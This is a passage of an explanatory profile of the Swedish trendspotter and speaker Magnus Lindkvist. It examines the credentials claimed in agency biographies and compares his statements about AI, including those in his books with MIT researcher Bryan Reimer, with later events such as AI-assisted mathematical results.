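The other distinction is a place among "the top ten speakers in the world in 2014", which Content credits to MeetingsNet, an American trade publication for meeting planners. Such a list did exist. eSpeakers' *Eric de Groot*, a profile of a Dutch meeting designer, says that de Groot was on it and that MeetingsNet's editors picked speakers they had come across while travelling to events. They noticed him at a congress in Turkey. MeetingsNet published a similar list of twelve the next year, according to Speakers' Spotlight's *Three “Speakers’ Spotlight” Speakers Named to MeetingsNet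 “Top Speakers of 2015” List*.

None of this confirms that Lindkvist was on the 2014 list, but the claim is unlikely to be invented, because any competitor could have checked it at the time. The phrase "in the world" is more doubtful, because the editors could only choose among speakers they had seen. The list is better read as ten good speakers from one year's conferences.

The most common claim is that he has given more than a thousand keynotes. Content's biography, which mentions events of 2015 but not his 2016 book, says he gave them "over the past decade". Brilliant Minds used the same phrase in 2022. SpeakersNet now gives the same total alongside a career of "more than two decades", while the Copenhagen TV Festival says he gave them over three decades.

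These versions imply very different careers. A thousand talks in ten years is about two a week, which is possible for a busy speaker but leaves little time for running a consultancy and writing four books. Over twenty years it is about one a week. If he has been speaking for three decades, he started around 1996, about five years before the "intellectual Mondays" that he says led him to the trade. And if he had passed a thousand by 2015, the total should have grown noticeably since, even with his break from speaking during the pandemic. One a week over two decades is the most believable version, but nobody seems to have published a list of the talks.

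### Why the profiles agree

Agencies benefit from repeating such claims and have little reason to check them. Lexhed (2008), in *Att tala är guld*, quotes Talarforum's chief executive, Peter Storckenfeldt, as saying that clients had not heard of 80% of the speakers Talarforum matched them with. These clients have only the profile, perhaps a video and the agent's word to go on, so an impressive profile is worth money. Several agencies offer Lindkvist, and the easiest way for each to get a profile is to copy an existing one.

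The agencies share other phrases besides "unrelieved rock star". JLA, SPEAKERS and Speakers Corner all call TED "the world's leading trends forum", a strange description because TED stands for technology, entertainment and design. AMF Talent and Brilliant Minds use the same paragraph about his "fantastic timing" and "a global audience" laughing long after the talk.

Brilliant Minds' page repeats the claim of a thousand keynotes from other sources, though it looks like independent confirmation because Brilliant Minds is an organiser and not an agency. According to Content, an unnamed HR director in Britain called Lindkvist the best Swedish export since ABBA and meatballs. Chalmers later repeated the compliment without mentioning the HR director, changed "best" to "greatest", and wrote only that Lindkvist was "once described" that way. Leading Minds credits him with a thousand keynotes in three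 decades and, a few lines later, with a thousand in the past decade, evidently because it combined an old profile with a new one.

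## What does he say about AI, and how does it compare with events?

Lindkvist was talking about automation long before ChatGPT, and he was more open-minded about it then than he later became. Around 2011, he told Bowman that machines had already taken over "quite sophisticated human functions", such as recommending music, answering questions and stockbroking. He wondered whether anything was uniquely human, and whether billions of people would end up unemployed because machines did the driving and wrote the books and music. He left these questions open, saying that "the further ahead you look, the more open-minded you have to be".

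It was a good question when computers could barely write a usable paragraph. Machines can now write books and music, but billions of people haven't lost their jobs.

### A bottle of German wine

By May 2023, computers had learned to write well and Lindkvist had become more sceptical about AI. ChatGPT had been out for nearly six months when the German software company d.velop interviewed him ahead of its Düsseldorf conference. "We don't actually have AI today", he said in *A look into the future* (2023), at least not "in the sense of true intelligence". He said people had machine learning that scanned vast amounts of data and guessed what came next. He called it a fantastic tool and used it for research and writing, but said it remained "firmly in the head and hands of human beings" and that technology extended human imagination rather than replacing it.

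"Guessing what comes next" fairly describes how language models learn, since developers train them to predict the next piece of a text. But the training task doesn't limit what a model can do. A model that reliably predicts the next line of a correct proof needs something that works a lot like mathematical understanding. Lindkvist also didn't say what "true intelligence" would require, so it is hard to know what would prove him wrong.

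His forecasts about robots are easier to check. He thought engineers kept getting sidetracked by copying human hands and legs, which had been perfected over ages of evolution. He could imagine exoskeletons and better excavators but "no meaningful impact of robots". He said nobody would ever want a robot to give them a massage or cuddle their baby to sleep. He had thrown out his Roomba because he cleaned the floor better himself. He said he enjoyed using words like "ever" and "never", and he offered to bet a good bottle of German wine that he was right.

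He would probably have lost the wine he bet, although the part of the bet about babies looks safer. Factories were then already running nearly four million industrial robots, so the forecast only makes sense if he meant robots in homes or robots shaped like people. In 2024 the New York company Aescape began offering robot massages in Equinox gyms, and people paid for them.

He also told d.velop how he would divide work between people and machines. Flying an Airbus or scanning luggage is mostly "saming", his word for repetition, which bores people, but about 1% of cases need a fully engaged human who can improvise. One problem with this division is that people who watch a machine do the other 99% tend to lose attention and practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, and Bryan Reimer, who later wrote a book with Lindkvist, studies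 it in drivers.

### What AI lacks

In November 2024 Lindkvist made a different argument, about what people value. He told Faraguna that he can sometimes feel in advance that a client is a good match, and that AI won't be able to do this. He then credited the singer Nick Cave with the point that AI has been nowhere and endured nothing. "It has no intentions", Lindkvist said, and intentions are what people value in art: they want to know what the artist meant to say. (Cave had written about this in January 2023, after a fan sent him lyrics that ChatGPT had produced in his style.)

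Advances in AI can disprove a forecast more easily than they can disprove this argument. But the argument doesn't fit Lindkvist's story about "Enjoy the Silence", whose melody began as a deliberately irritating noise. Millions of people love the tune without knowing or caring what Martin Gore intended. The argument works better for live performances, where the audience has come to see a particular person, and it suits Lindkvist because he sells such performances.

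### A book with an MIT researcher

Reimer and Lindkvist's *How to Make AI Useful* (2025) came out in Britain in October and in the United States a month later. Reimer is a research scientist at MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics. MIT CTL (2025), the centre's press release, credits him with more than 300 publications and with advisory roles in government and industry. He has a research record in automation, which Lindkvist lacks. Lindkvist contributed trendspotting and experience of explaining things to executives. The press release also quotes praise from Joseph Coughlin, who is not an independent reviewer because he directs the MIT AgeLab, where Reimer also works.

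The library service Hoopla lists Lindkvist as the only author and describes the book as "an overview of AI as a concept" for ordinary readers who feel shut out by the jargon. According to the description, the book is deliberately not a manual, because a manual would be out of date by publication. The description may date from before Reimer joined.

The book divides the progress of AI into three phases:

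- **Wow** is the phase of fascination. An article for Duke CE, an executive education company, evidently by the two authors, gives the examples of summarising a 10,000-word article instantly and writing code in seconds.
- **Whoa** is the phase of difficulty, when organisations try to make the technology work at scale. Lindkvist's example is financial technology firms that tried to replace their customer service departments with AI and soon reversed course.
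- **Grow** is the phase of useful adoption, when people stop noticing the technology. His example of how long this can take is paying by smartphone, which he says needed nearly thirty years of development.

The customer service example probably refers to the Swedish payments company Klarna. In 2024 Klarna said its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, and in 2025 it began hiring people again after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered. But Klarna kept the assistant, so the reversal was only partial.

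The Duke CE article acknowledges that the first two phases restate the Hype Cycle, Gartner's curve of how expectations of a technology rise, collapse and partly recover. Gartner has since hired Lindkvist to present his version at its conference.

The phases are easy to remember and probably help executives who feel let down by their first AI project. They are less useful for prediction. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 to 2016 and found that only a handful of technologies had moved along the curve as expected. Many disappeared. Gartner's *Leading Beyond the Buzzword Economy*, the abstract of Lindkvist's keynote of 29 September 2026, lists blockchain, the metaverse and AI together as "wild promises". The metaverse went through the Wow and Whoa phases but has not yet reached Grow. A company in the Whoa phase therefore can't tell from the framework whether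 to persist or give up.

It is also unclear which phase AI is in. The 2025 press release describes AI as developing from a gimmick into a disruptive force "and now" an indispensable tool, which sounds like the Grow phase. But by August 2026, Lindkvist reportedly said AI was only just entering the Whoa phase.

### After the bubble

That later account comes from a webinar he gave for Supply Chain Media, a logistics publisher. No recording seems to be publicly available, so the only source for what he said is Celebrity Speakers' *Keynote Speaker Magnus Lindkvist on AI and the Future of Innovation* (2026), a summary by an agency that sells his talks. The summary rarely quotes him directly, and some of the wording is probably the agency's.

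According to the summary, Lindkvist argued that the true AI revolution "has not even begun". He said technologies usually change society quietly, after the bubble has burst and the hype has cooled. Because today's executives are fitting new software to old business models, he expected the real change to come from "AI natives", young people who have grown up with the technology. In his view, companies such as OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia are building the infrastructure, but others will build the businesses that matter. He said that AI in supply chains is for now a helpful assistant to individuals, and that automating a whole company will require "a decade-long view".

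He supported this with three comparisons, the best of which is electricity. Thomas Edison switched on his Pearl Street power station in Manhattan in 1882, with 82 customers, according to Simpson's newsletter essay *Invisible technology* (2025). Lindkvist says full electrification then took nearly fifty years in North America and longer in Western Europe. The economic historian Paul David reported similar delays in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and took about two more decades to reach half.

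David's explanation also supports what Lindkvist says about old business models. A steam engine drove a whole factory through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand near the shafts. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories around the flow of work. A company that adds a chatbot to an unchanged process may be making the same mistake as the owners who only replaced the engine.

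Lindkvist's own illustration is weaker. He showed a 1919 magazine article marvelling at heated bathtubs as evidence that commentators had overlooked what electricity would do for manufacturing. But by 1919 electric motors already supplied about half the power in American factories, so factory owners had seen their value even if commentators had not.

The railway comparison fits less well. Lindkvist is right that many American operators went bankrupt while their tracks remained. But the first transcontinental line opened in 1869, so customers could use it for four years before the crash of 1873. Rails also last for decades, while the chips in a data centre are outdated within a few years. If AI companies went bankrupt, their successors would inherit buildings and power lines but would soon have to replace the chips, which are the most expensive part.

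His third comparison is with the dot-com boom, in which AltaVista, an early search engine, lost out to Google. He says the winners were the next generation, who built on what the crash left behind. But Google started in 1998, about a year and a half before the crash, and Amazon, one of the pioneers, is still the largest online retailer in the United States. Some of the eventual winners therefore already existed during the hype, and it would be risky to assume that today's AI leaders can't also win.

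### Ten years or fifty?

These comparisons make a slow revolution plausible, but they don't show that it will take a decade. Electricity took about fifty years, while the web went from its public debut in 1991 to Google's stock market listing in 2004. Lindkvist also chose technologies that spread slowly. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and by 2013 more than half of American adults had a smartphone. Smartphones spread quickly partly because mobile networks already existed, and AI has a similar advantage because people can use it on phones and computers they already own. AI can also write software and do research, so it may speed up its own development, which electricity couldn't do.

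Figures from the second half of 2026 do support him on adoption by companies. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, with use at work rising only gradually. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit from AI was flat at 37%. This is roughly what one would expect if most companies were still at the one-big-motor stage. The Census figure needs some care because it counts businesses, most of which are small. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.

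But events have overtaken him on what AI can do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 23 November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. It uses no random choices and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the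 network, and researchers had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

Lindkvist could still say that people chose these problems. Alpöge also guided the approach to the proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). But the imagination behind the algorithm came mostly from the machine, which Lindkvist had ruled out in 2023. "We don't actually have AI today" was at least debatable when he said it, but it would be very hard to defend now. Putting AI on a list with the metaverse looked odd less than two months after his Gartner keynote.

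Both sets of facts can be true because they concern different things. A company has to change its procedures, contracts and staff before it benefits much from AI, whereas a mathematician can just start using it. Lindkvist's historical comparisons are about how slowly companies reorganise, so they are little guide to how fast the technology itself improves. In mathematics, the revolution has plainly begun without a bubble bursting first.

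### "Philosophical doom-mongering"

Lindkvist has said little about AI safety. His clearest remark is in the MIT CTL press release, where he calls "philosophical doom-mongering about AI" interesting but "not particularly useful for leaders who want to make a difference". He doesn't say there whether the warnings are true. He also dismisses beginners' manuals in the same remark. The publisher likewise says in its description of the book that it isn't about "robot overlords or utopian tech dreams".

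He came closer to taking a position in 2023, when he told d.velop that "machines will always be our slaves". He was objecting to the word "relationship", which he thought made technology sound human, and he gave no reason why people would always stay in control. He doesn't seem to have said publicly how companies should test advanced AI, whether governments should restrict it, or how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

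Other people have become more specific. Forbes Australia (November 2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Lindkvist doesn't seem to have responded to this. The forecast has a deadline, and a leader who believed it would have to decide, for example, how much access to give AI systems. So at least some of the warnings would be useful to leaders if true.

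In the webinar, Lindkvist also argued that most crises are "grey rhinos", the writer Michele Wucker's term for large, visible threats that people ignore. He said leaders avoid responsibility by calling them "black swans", meaning that nobody could have foreseen them. A danger that prominent researchers describe in public years ahead seems like it could be a grey rhino, but he hasn't said whether he would count it as one.

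He also showed a chart of four centuries of writing in English, French and German. Words about progress became much more common during the Industrial Revolution and declined towards the end of the 20th century, while words about risk and worry increased. The chart supports his view that the present is an anxious time, but it can't show whether the anxiety is justified, which is the same difficulty he had with peak oil.

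### Poisoned

Lindkvist's next book, also with Reimer, is *Poisoned: Why preparing for the future can destroy your business* (2027). It isn't out yet, although Celebrity Speakers dates it to 2026. The Finnish bookseller Suomalainen lists it for 13 March 2027 and the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln for 16 September 2027, so the publisher may have postponed it.

The book's main case is the car industry, and it draws on interviews with more than two dozen people from that industry. According to the publisher's description, carmakers talked for more than a decade about electric, self-driving and connected cars. They spent enormous sums and reorganised themselves, yet many became weaker. Nearly every important prediction contained some truth, but the overall picture was misleading. Electric cars did arrive, for example, but their success also depended on batteries, charging networks, industrial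 policy and China. Technologies that were supposed to reinforce one another competed for money and talent. The book blames five organisational "poisons", called Time, Status, Identity, True Lies and the Edges.

SpeakersNet calls the general idea the Preparedness Paradox. In its account, a forecast becomes a strategy, which then gets a budget, deadlines, and people whose careers depend on it. By then the company has trouble responding to any other future. Established companies therefore have to be "right expensively", while newcomers can be "wrong cheaply".

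There are real examples of this. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, its self-driving taxi company, before it stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. Toyota kept selling hybrids while critics faulted it for being slow to go electric, and it remained the world's largest carmaker. But the Chinese company BYD prepared early for electric cars, committed heavily to them and became the world's largest maker of them. Waymo, the outsider that got driverless taxis onto American streets, also spent billions over more than a decade. To show that preparation itself weakened the carmakers, the book would have to compare them with similar companies that prepared less, and separate the effect of preparation from that of Chinese competition. Interviews alone can't do that, because people remember their old forecasts in light of what happened later.

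Lindkvist has turned the argument into his featured keynote for 2027, "Be Wrong Cheaply", which adds AI to his older advice about inexpensive experiments. SpeakersNet says AI can "accelerate yesterday's logic at extraordinary speed" inside established companies, while giving outsiders cheaper ways to experiment around them. This view of AI is more urgent than the one in the webinar summary. In the talk, Lindkvist also tells leaders to "keep competing futures alive". A company that followed this advice would have to plan for the possibility that AI changes its business in much less than a decade.
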